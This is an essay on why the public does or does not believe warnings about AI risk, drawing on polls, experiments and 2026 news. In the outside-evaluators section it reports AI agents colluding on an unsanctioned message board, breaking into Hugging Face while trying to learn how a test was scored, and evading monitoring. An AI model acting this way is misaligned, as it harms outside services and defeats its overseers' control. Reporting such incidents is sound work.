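In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. It said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. All three companies have since built much more powerful models. Companies seldom warn that their main product could cause human extinction, so many people suspect they have another motive.

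AI companies may have a financial motive for warning of danger. According to Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (March 2026), executives who describe AI as immensely powerful and dangerous reinforce the idea that only a few companies can build it safely. Such descriptions may frighten consumers but appeal to investors. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that responsible companies should build the most powerful AI before careless ones do, and Anthropic raised $30 billion in February 2026.

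Another possible motive is to get favourable rules. In *Why People Don’t Trust AI and What To Do About It*, Andrew Ng, an AI researcher who founded the training company DeepLearning.AI, warns against spreading fear to win laws that hold back competing products, such as open-source models. He also thinks leading companies compare AI to nuclear weapons to make it seem extraordinarily powerful. In his view, this hype has badly damaged trust in the whole field.

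Ng cites a survey by the public relations firm Edelman in which 49% of Americans rejected the growing use of AI and 17% embraced it. Those figures show that AI is unpopular, but not that the warnings made it so. Ng also has a stake in AI, since his company teaches people to use it. Most people qualified to comment on AI have some stake in it, so dismissing everyone who does would leave few experts to listen to.

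The companies' heads also accuse each other. In April 2026 Amodei repeated his warning of a "serious employment crisis", just after Anthropic had announced a model so powerful that the company gave only a few partners access. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called this "fear-based marketing", according to Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them*. Altman had signed the 2023 statement himself, and a month earlier Axios had named him among the executives giving bleak warnings.

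### Amodei's reply

In an August 2026 reply to his critics, quoted by Willison (2026), Amodei agrees that the public has a negative view of AI but denies that warnings are the main cause. He calls the problem "fundamentally a crisis of trust" in companies, governments and the technology industry, with causes that go back decades. He expects people to dismiss an advertisement saying that AI will cure cancer, and thinks "actually curing cancer" would win them over.

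Amodei also points out that Anthropic has supported policies that would slow the leading AI companies and give smaller rivals an advantage (Ma, 2026, *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*). It would be odd for a company trying to hold back competitors to support such policies. But a sceptic could answer that a rule that slows every leading company can still benefit the one best prepared to comply with it.

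Ma adds that Amodei and Altman have both softened their warnings about jobs as their companies prepare to go public. If frightening people attracted investors, the two men would have had reason to continue, so the change suggests that the warnings were bad for business. It also suggests that what executives say about danger depends on what their companies need at the time. They may instead have changed their minds about jobs.

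Amodei is probably right that the distrust is older than the warnings. Common Dreams (2026), a progressive news site, reports a similar argument from the technology journalist Russell Brandom, who blames people's experience of social media. Brandom cites a survey in which 64% of Americans said social media had harmed democracy. The warnings could still add to the distrust. Researchers could test this by showing a random half of their participants an executive's warning and then asking everyone how much they trusted the company.

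A cure for cancer might not have the effect Amodei hopes for. It would show that AI is useful, but people could still doubt that the companies will control it. Earle and Siegrist's model suggests that people who distrust a company's motives may discount even a good record.

### Believing the warning but not the company

TechSpot reports a CNBC poll that asked Americans aged 18 to 34 whether they trusted nine technology leaders to act responsibly on AI. At least 65% said no about each leader. Satya Nadella of Microsoft was the most trusted, at 35%, followed by Altman (31%), Elon Musk (30%) and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta (29%). Amodei got 24%, and Alex Karp of the defence contractor Palantir came last with 19%.

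The poll's gap in trust between Amodei, who is known for his warnings, and Zuckerberg, who rejects the gloomiest forecasts, is poor evidence that warnings reduce trust. Altman has given warnings too, and he came second. The answers for Nadella add up to 100%, so respondents apparently had to say yes or no, and anyone who had never heard of Amodei would probably have said no. Many people may not have heard of him. Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026), a survey in which 1,087 adults recorded spoken answers, found that most respondents knew too little about the AI companies to tell them apart.

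CNBC's question was also about social trust, not source credibility. People can believe these men when they say AI is dangerous without wanting to rely on them to manage it. Slingshot Strategies quoted Musk's claims that AI is an existential risk and more dangerous than nuclear warheads, and asked whether respondents trusted him to manage that risk. His warnings resonated with many of them, but a majority did not trust him to manage the risk. Several pointed out, unprompted, that he was building the technology he warned about.

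Other evidence suggests that people believe the warnings. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) describes a Politico poll in which most Americans accepted AI leaders' claims that the technology could destroy humanity.

Distrust of a company affects how people respond to its warnings differently from how they respond to its reassurances. When a phone company says that its mast is safe, a villager who distrusts the company has a reason to worry more. Brandom reacted similarly to Zuckerberg's optimism, writing that "the fact that Zuckerberg isn’t worried makes me more worried". If the phone company said that the mast was dangerous, the villager's distrust and the company's message would both make her worry.

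AI companies may convince people of the danger but not of the companies' preferred solution, which is usually that they should keep building AI carefully. Their opponents can also use the warnings against them. In November 2026 Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal reported that the plaintiffs cite company leaders' own warnings that the technology could threaten humanity. They can do so without trusting the leaders, because an admission that harms the speaker is useful evidence even when the speaker is otherwise unreliable. Lawsuits like this also give companies more to lose by issuing warnings, which weakens the charge that the warnings are marketing but gives executives a reason to say less.

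### Is a delay more convincing than a statement?

If people believe speakers who have something to lose, a company that delays a profitable model should be more convincing than one that only issues a statement. But this depends on what people think the company gains from the delay.

In an invented example, a woman thinks an AI company is equally likely to be sincerely worried or to want attention. She expects 90% of worried companies and 60% of attention-seeking ones to issue a public warning, so a warning should raise her estimate that the company is worried from 50% to 60%. Delaying a release is rarer. If she expects it from 20% of worried companies and 5% of attention-seeking ones, a delay alone should raise her estimate from 50% to 80%. But if she thinks delays bring good publicity, and expects them from 15% of attention-seeking companies, a delay should raise it only to 57%, slightly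 less than a warning would.

Even real delays have been open to the suspicion that they are marketing. A few months after Altman's remark about fear-based marketing, OpenAI said it was slowing the release of its own Astra model because of the model's "critical" cyber capabilities, according to TechSpot. News had recently broken that an OpenAI model had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and other online services. OpenAI may have been worried about the danger, but it also had a reputation to repair. Saying that a model is too dangerous to release quickly also tells customers how capable it is. A delay would be more convincing if outsiders could check what the company had given up, and if the announcement didn't also advertise the model.

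The best sign that people are impressed when a company acts against its own interests comes from a decision about military use. Slingshot Strategies told respondents that Anthropic had refused to let the military use its technology for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, and that the government then blacklisted it. People of both parties praised the refusal, and some treated the blacklisting as proof that Anthropic was right.

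However, the survey question described the refusal and its cost, so every respondent knew about them. Many other Americans probably did not, and a few months later only 24% of young adults in CNBC's poll trusted Amodei. People may also have praised Anthropic because they dislike surveillance and autonomous weapons. The survey didn't measure whether the refusal made them more likely to believe Anthropic's warnings about AI.

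### What campaigners say

AI safety campaigners have no AI model to sell, which should help them, though some critics suspect them of helping the companies by making AI sound more powerful than it is. Audiences also expect campaigners, like the lawyer who sues phone companies, to warn of danger whatever the evidence. People therefore learn little from the fact that a campaigner is worried, and campaigners have to persuade them through the content of the warning.

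Trippenbach and colleagues tested which messages might make people act, for example by signing a petition. In October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans four messages at a time, picked at random from a set of 18, and asked them to choose the most and least compelling. Each person did this 15 times. The set had three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and extinction.

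Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by those about children, and messages about extinction did worst. According to the paper's summary, extinction was the weakest theme in every demographic group, but in the results it ranked fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

The authors work for Seismic Foundation, Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, and wrote the paper to find out how to mobilise the public behind AI regulation. They say early warnings of mortal danger moved them to act, so they had no obvious wish to see the extinction messages fail. But the result supports the strategy they recommend, which is to campaign on everyday harms.

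Another limit of the test is that it ranks messages against each other, so extinction could come last even if it moved many people to act. Three messages are also a small sample for each theme, and one unpopular message about an AI therapist lowered the average for mental health. People can also be wrong about what would move them, as Cohen's students were about their parties. In Seismic's focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the threat to their own job with political action, because they thought it was up to them to retrain. The winning theme might therefore produce fewer petitions than its score suggests.

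Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that extinction messages fail because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and find it hard to care about dangers unlike anything in their own lives. The ranking of messages doesn't test these explanations, but it is weak evidence against the first. Messages about weapons of mass destruction also remind people of death, and they did better than messages about inequality. The third explanation fits better, since people have seen what bombs do but have never seen an AI take over.

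### An evening at Harvard

A longer argument seems to do better, at least with people who choose to hear it. In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, then answered objections from the physicist Greg Kestin and questions from the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports how likely the audience thought it was that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad if companies could develop it largely unimpeded. About 180 people attended, and 89 answered both before and after the event.

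The median estimate rose from 50% to 70%. This makes the effect look larger than it was, because people chose from broad bands, and the median moved up by one band. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people did not change their answer. Those who knew least about the subject moved most:

| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change (points) |
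|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The drop among experts comes from only two people. The rise among newcomers is more interesting because it shows that a well-known campaigner can persuade people who have heard little of his case.

But this was a friendly audience. Before Soares spoke, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% in a national poll in 2023. People who didn't find him credible probably didn't attend. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and if some of them left early because they were unimpressed, the results make the talk look more persuasive than it was. There was no comparison group, so some people may have raised their estimates to be polite, or just because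 they had spent an hour thinking about extinction. Soares also co-wrote the study.

The Harvard results are compatible with those of the message test. Kestin and Soares measured how likely people thought a catastrophe was after an hour of argument, while Trippenbach and colleagues measured which short message people found most compelling without hearing the reasoning behind it. Campaigners could therefore be persuasive to people who attend a lecture but have trouble getting people to attend.

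### Do extinction warnings distract from other harms?

Some critics object to extinction warnings because they think the warnings draw attention away from harms AI is already causing, such as biased decisions and fake pornography. They believe even a sincere campaigner can do damage this way.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings of existential risk make people less concerned about AI's present harms. They ran three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain in 2024. Some participants read five news headlines about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read headlines about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten all the headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they differed in content but not in tone.

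In two of the experiments, the extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines did not consistently lower concern about present harms. In the first experiment, people who read them also rated AI as slightly more capable of causing present harms. In the second, they rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, just short of significance after correction for the number of tests. This drop did not appear in the third and largest experiment, where people in every condition thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than a catastrophe.

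This is good evidence that readers don't stop caring about biased algorithms after a few headlines about extinction. It can't show how those headlines affect politicians, journalists and funders, who have limited time and money. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point and leaves the question about institutions open. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) also considers evidence on policy and public debate, and finds the charge of distraction largely unsupported because attention to present harms has held steady or grown.

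### The message or the speaker?

None of these three studies shows that people distrust campaigners. Trippenbach and colleagues did not attribute their messages to anyone, so the message about extinction ranked last without a campaigner's name attached. The headlines used by Hoes and Gilardi looked like ordinary news. In the Harvard study, everyone heard the same speaker. The polls about trust mostly cover companies, their heads and politicians, so they don't show whether people distrust campaigners either.

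The studies therefore suggest that the main problem for campaigners may be the message, in which case a more trusted speaker would not help much. People accept that AI could be catastrophic and say they are worried, but other harms seem more likely and more relevant to their lives. That would explain how 73% of Americans can be concerned about human survival while extinction comes last in a test of what would make them act.

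Companies seem to have the opposite problem, since many people believe their warnings but don't want them in charge. Better wording won't fix that.

Researchers could test both conclusions by giving people a warning about either jobs or extinction, signed by an AI executive, a safety campaigner or nobody. They should ask readers whether they believe the warning, whether they trust the signatory to deal with the danger, and whether they would sign a petition. They should also include a real petition, because people who say they would sign one often don't.

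## Who else could be believed about AI risk?

People who want the public to take AI risk seriously can look beyond company heads and professional campaigners. A good messenger would understand AI, share the audience's values, gain nothing by alarming or calming people, and have a record that people can check. The table gives a rough judgement of eight candidates on these points.

| Speaker | Expertise in AI | Shared values | Independence from gain | Record people can check |
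|---|---|---|---|---|
| University scientists | High, but they disagree | Varies by party | Fairly high, apart from industry funding | Long in science, short on AI |
| Governments and their testing institutes | High in the institutes | Depends on who is in power | No product to sell, but they want investment | Short |
| Outside evaluators | High | Unknown to most people | Need companies to give them access | Published reports |
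| Dissenting insiders | High | Unknown to most people | They lose by speaking, at least at first | Usually none |
| Clergy | Low | High for believers | High | On moral questions only |
| Doctors | Low outside medicine | Probably high | High | Long in medicine |
| Politicians | Mostly low | High for their own side | They want votes and donations | Disputed |
| Online creators | Varies | High for followers | Low when a campaign pays them | Known to followers |

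None of them does well on all four. Most people have never heard of the speakers who understand AI best, and the speakers they already know and like tend to know little about AI.

### University scientists

Scientists are the most trusted group in the polls. Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) reports that 54% of Americans had at least some trust in independent scientists to make decisions about AI. The figure was 47% for the general public, 41% for state governments and 36% for Congress. Only 13% had a lot of trust in the heads of AI companies, and 34% had none.

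That question was about making decisions, and someone could want scientists in charge without believing a particular warning. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) asked 2,000 American adults whom they trusted for guidance on AI safety. The survey was done for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on the most powerful AI. University researchers came first, and international bodies, researchers at nonprofits and independent technology journalists also did well.

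One in five people trusted nobody. The share was 35% among people who had never used AI and 30% among people very concerned about its long-term effects. Many of the most worried people therefore trust no source, so their worry can't depend on trusting one.

*U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026), a University of Wisconsin–Madison survey of 2,519 adults, found that trust in scientists to keep the public's interests in mind differs by political party, though it gives no figures for the difference. People who gave science little authority were slightly more likely to see AI as very risky for society than those who gave it a lot (53% against 48%). Scientists' warnings are unlikely to explain why the first group is worried.

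AI experts may also seem to want different things from everyone else. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), 73% of AI experts expected AI to have a good effect on how people do their jobs, compared with 23% of American adults. For medical care, the figures were 84% and 44%. A worker who fears for her job could reasonably doubt that such experts share her interests. But a warning from someone in an optimistic profession is more surprising, so it should count for more.

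Scientists disagree about the worst risks, however. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a University College London survey of more than 4,000 researchers, which suggests that most were not concerned about an existential threat. The article dates from 2025, and AI has advanced a lot since, so some may have changed their minds. Still, a professor who warns of extinction can't honestly claim the kind of consensus that climate scientists have, and opponents can easily find another professor who disagrees.

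### Governments and their testing institutes

Trust in governments to regulate AI varies widely between countries. In a 2025 Ipsos survey of 30 countries, reported by Stanford HAI, 81% of people in Singapore trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, compared with 39% in Britain and 31% in the United States, the lowest of the 30. In a Pew survey that spring, the American figure was 44%, but Pew asked about regulating AI "effectively" rather than responsibly. Across the 25 countries in Pew's survey, a median of 53% trusted the European Union to regulate AI, 37% the United States and 27% China.

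Trust in a regulator differs from belief in its warnings. The trade article *AI at a crossroads as distrust rises ahead of 2026 elections* reports an Edelman survey that comes closer to measuring belief in warnings. Only a quarter of participants saw American government leaders and regulators as trusted voices on AI.

A distrusted government could still give a persuasive warning if nobody expected it. Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which most voters thought the Trump administration and Congress took the risks too lightly. If the administration announced that a particular model was too dangerous to release, people would have less reason to think it was being alarmist out of habit, though they might suspect that a quarrel with the company was behind the warning.

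Testing institutes may be more credible than ministers. Britain's AI Security Institute employs specialists who test powerful models, and it doesn't sell any. But it belongs to a government that also wants AI companies to invest in Britain. The agriculture ministry had a similar conflict during the BSE crisis, when it both promoted farming and protected people who ate beef. The polls described here asked about governments in general, so they can't show whether people would believe the institute more than they believe ministers.

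### Outside evaluators

METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has begun to build a public record. In August 2026 it published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, about how OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had supposedly isolated from one another, had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

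The report is alarming, but it describes something that happened, and it includes details that a campaigner might have left out. For example, the agent was trying to find out how a test worked, which is less frightening than trying to take over the world. An evaluator that reports such details is easier to believe when it finds something worse.

METR's weakness is that it needs access to the companies' systems. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) describes several ways for an agent to avoid OpenAI's monitoring, which METR found during three weeks of testing with deep access and could hardly have found from outside. A sceptic may wonder whether an evaluator softens its findings to keep that access, although these findings were unflattering to OpenAI.

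Most of the public probably hasn't heard of METR, so it may influence them mainly through journalists and politicians who use its reports. If so, METR's signature on a leaflet would achieve little, even if its findings were the best thing in it.

### Insiders who dissent

An AI researcher who criticises the laboratory that employs her is in much the same position as the phone company engineer who warns about his employer's mast. She knows what the company is doing and may lose her job for talking about it. But outsiders often can't tell why an employee and a company fell out.

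In October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that the company called their conduct a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found they broke policies on handling sensitive information. OpenAI said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

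The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak communicated with METR, and said that talking to METR was the job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement over safety.

Someone who believes the researchers has good evidence that they are sincere, since they lost their jobs over what they did, while someone who believes OpenAI will see three employees who mishandled confidential information and now have a grievance. A rumour about a pay dispute would make the engineer's warning much less convincing, and OpenAI's account could do the same to the researchers' warning. The dismissals are also better evidence of relations inside the company than of how dangerous its models are.

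An insider who leaves an AI company may soon look like a campaigner. Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic in 2022 and founded the nonprofit Palisade Research. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* describes him advising video makers and appearing with Senator Bernie Sanders in a viral video. He still has the expertise he gained at Anthropic, but an audience can no longer treat each new warning as unexpected or as a sacrifice on his part.

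### Doctors and clergy

The Collective Intelligence Project, which studies public attitudes to AI, has asked more than 6,000 people in 70 countries whom they trust. CleanTechnica's *Study Suggests People Trust AI More That Government And Social Media* reports that only family doctors and public research institutions ranked above AI chatbots. Faith leaders, civil servants and companies ranked below them, and 58% of people trusted chatbots more than they trusted their elected representatives.

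In the Washington AI Network poll, by contrast, 45% of Americans trusted Congress more than AI and 24% trusted AI more. The two results don't contradict each other, because the countries and questions differ, but a campaign in the United States shouldn't rely on the global ranking. Doctors did very well in both, and Americans preferred them to AI by 63% to 16%.

This trust presumably comes from medicine, and it may not extend to a doctor's opinion of superintelligence. Doctors would speak with more authority about what AI does to their patients. In the same American poll, 28% of adults had asked a chatbot about a symptom or medicine in the past week. A paediatrician could also speak about children and chatbots, and messages about children did well in tests by Trippenbach and colleagues.

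Clergy have a better claim to be heard on moral questions than on technical ones. Pope Leo XIV devoted his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, published in May 2026, to protecting the human person in the age of AI. In October, according to Catholic World News, he told AI scientists that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under human oversight. Listeners can agree with him on this without believing he understands how language models work.

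Pope Francis's encyclical on the climate is the nearest precedent, and it is not encouraging, because conservative American Catholics who knew about it gave him less credibility on the subject. Pope Leo may do better, since AI divides Americans less than climate change did in 2015, but this is a guess. Publishing an encyclical shows that a pope is concerned but is not evidence that he has persuaded anyone.

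### Politicians and online creators

A politician who warns about AI may persuade their supporters but put off their opponents, so campaigners have tried to recruit from both sides. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. The signatories included Steve Bannon, President Trump's former strategist, and Susan Rice, who had worked for Presidents Obama and Biden.

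The institute's head of communications told The Philadelphia Inquirer that Bannon, Sanders, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck and the left-wing consumer advocate Ralph Nader had also endorsed a later declaration. Its principles included keeping humans in charge and holding AI companies accountable. The newspaper notes that these allies don't necessarily share the movement's most extreme fears, so their signatures are better evidence that they agree on holding AI companies accountable than that they agree on the risk of extinction.

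A mixed list of signatories could persuade a reader because she trusts one of them, or because she reasons that people who agree on so little must have a good reason to agree on this. But it could fail if she mainly notices a signatory she dislikes, as Republicans seem to have done when Democrats warned about the climate. Nobody can tell from the names alone which of these happened.

Online creators have audiences that campaign groups lack. In 2025 and 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer, the YouTube channel of ControlAI, a British campaign group, attracted slightly more than 8,000 views in total. One paid collaboration with a creator got 1.6 million views. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 projects of this kind. An eight-week fellowship in Berkeley required its creators to devote 60% of their output to AI's effects on society.

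Payment may reduce the independence that made the creators attractive. David Sacks, formerly the White House's adviser on AI, already complains of a "Doomer Industrial Complex", and a list of sponsored videos is useful evidence for him. Hank Green, whose science channel carried one of ControlAI's paid videos, said he leans towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us". His doubts may make him more believable to sceptical viewers, but they also make him a poor spokesman for the view that AI probably will kill us.

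Views don't measure belief either. Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI dangers, told an audience that one of his videos flopped until he changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder". It then got 10 million views. Spartz had found a basis for the word in Anthropic's research, but viewers who expected a murder and got a laboratory experiment may trust his next title less.

### The few direct tests

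Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* describes the most relevant recent test, two rounds of focus groups held in July and August 2026 with separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, people listen to a script and turn a dial to show how they feel about each part.

In July, the script argued that people should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned about them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. More details of the Hugging Face break-in became public before the August sessions, so the researchers replaced the executives' warnings with the story of the break-in. They report that the story had a "sizable persuasive effect". Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified.

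The new script differed from the old one in several ways, and any of them could have caused the improvement. It removed the named sources, added new evidence and an admission that AI risk sounds like science fiction, and replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that it is dehumanising. People may believe events more than executives, since an actual break-in gives them a reason to worry even if they distrust everyone who builds AI.

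The researchers did not randomly assign people to a script, and focus groups are small. If the August groups included a few more people already nervous about technology, the new script would have looked better than it was. News about AI during those weeks could also have made people more receptive, even if they had missed the story about Hugging Face.

The conservatives' reaction in July is also hard to interpret as a response to party cues, because the script named three executives together and it's unclear from the groups which name put people off. One of the three was Musk, who has been a prominent ally of Trump, so conservatives might have been expected to listen to him.

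Engagious also found in July that people supported six proposed policies, including government tests of AI systems and an emergency "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophe. If this finding holds more widely, campaigners may be able to win support for regulation without finding someone who can convince the public about extinction.

Zhang (2026), in *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, describes a Chinese experiment that varied the messenger more carefully. In this online study from April 2026, 635 adults saw an invented post on Weibo, a Chinese social media site, for 40 seconds. The post described a "visible" or "invisible" AI risk and came from one of six sources: scientists, the government, AI companies, traditional media, popular science commentators or an AI. Zhang measured trust in AI and in science before and after the post, along with how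 credible people found the information and how much they feared AI.

Random assignment makes this a much better design than the focus groups. But with six sources and two kinds of risk, each combination had only about 53 people, and each source had about 106. A comparison between two sources can therefore reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more, which is larger than many of the messenger effects found for other hazards. Zhang posted the data in June 2026 but does not seem to have published the results yet. The results may not apply to countries where people see their government and media very differently.

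The clearest published result is still the American experiment by Brodeur and colleagues, in which it made almost no difference whether a scientist or a journalist described AI's effects on the environment. Reading about AI's energy use also lowered people's ratings of AI's effect on humanity in general by 10.5 points on a scale from −100 to 100. This drop was statistically significant with either messenger, which supports the importance of content.

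That experiment didn't test a warning of catastrophe, and both its messengers were fairly respectable. The preference for scientists over other speakers therefore rests mainly on polls, and the preference for real incidents over executives' opinions on the focus groups. The proposals to use doctors, clergy, evaluators, dissenting insiders, creators or politicians from both parties are based on general trust or on analogy with climate change and vaccines, where unexpected messengers had mixed results.

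### Is AI risk becoming partisan?

If AI becomes a partisan issue, any speaker people associate with one party will lose part of the audience. So far, Republicans and Democrats disagree much more about who should manage AI than about whether it is dangerous.

The table orders results from several polls by the gap between the parties. Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* reports a 2025 poll. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers 1,320 adults surveyed in June and July 2026, and Fox News polled voters in May 2026. *Trump and AI* is a September 2026 survey of 1,007 likely voters. The table also includes one result from the Wisconsin survey.

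| Poll | View | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eom and colleagues | AI is very risky for society | 49% | 47% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | AI's effect on the country will be negative | 41% | 36% |
| Cobb County Courier | AI will threaten the future of humanity | 60% | 53% |
| *Trump and AI* | Safety is a higher priority than innovation | 80% | 73% |
| Fox News | The US should coordinate with other countries on AI | About 60% | About 40% |
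| Annenberg Public Policy Center | The government has done too little to regulate AI | 80% | 58% |
| *Trump and AI* | Disapprove of Trump's handling of AI policy | 86% | 18% |

Answers to the question about Trump partly reflect what people think of him overall. But 77% of Republicans approved of his performance as president, while only 40% approved of his handling of AI and 42% were unsure. Many Republicans have evidently not taken their view of AI policy from him so far.

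There are some signs of a widening political divide. YouGov's figures show concern about human extinction rising among liberals but not conservatives. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* reports that by February 2026 Democrats had become more doubtful than Republicans about the government's ability to regulate AI. This resembles the change in trust in the CDC after Trump returned to office, and a government warning about AI might now meet a similar reaction.

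Other trends point the other way. Between the two Annenberg Public Policy Center surveys, in early spring and summer 2026, the share of Republicans who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI rose from 53% to 58%, and the share of Democrats rose from 77% to 80%. Those changes are small enough to be chance, but opposition to building data centres nearby rose by too much to be chance, from 39% to 54% among Republicans and from 57% to 69% among Democrats.

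China could divide the parties more than the danger of AI does. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. They were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind, and Trump's voters were especially keen to keep the lead. A messenger who asks conservatives to accept a slower pace therefore needs an answer about China. Some conservative men in the Engagious groups worried that nothing would bind China if America regulated itself, but most of them supported a binding international agreement.

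Voters don't clearly favor either party on AI. Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) found in September that 42% of voters thought Democrats would handle AI better and 29% preferred Republicans. Two weeks earlier, Rothschild's *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (2026) had reported a small Republican lead in a New York Times/Siena poll. Since the polls disagree, many voters probably have no firm view of where the parties stand.

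The industry's election spending has not clearly followed party lines either. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) tracked spending by super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. The two leading AI networks spent $50.7 million in the 2026 primaries. One, Leading the Future, got much of its money from an OpenAI executive and investors in the company. The other, Public First, opposes the industry's campaign against regulation.

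Of that money, $21.3 million went to supporting or opposing Alex Bores in a single Democratic primary in New York. Bores, who had written a state bill to regulate AI, lost. Voters can't learn from a fight between Democrats which party is worried about AI, though they may learn that the industry is worried about regulation. Bores said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

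Most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs backed in the general election lost, including the candidate in their biggest race, in South Carolina. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that Public First called the results "a crushing blow" to the industry's efforts against regulation. But Democrats did well across the country, so those candidates might have lost anyway. The Quinnipiac University Poll is better evidence of what voters want, and in it 71% preferred candidates who supported stricter limits on AI. As long as that majority lasts, politicians in both parties have a reason not to be seen as dismissing the danger.
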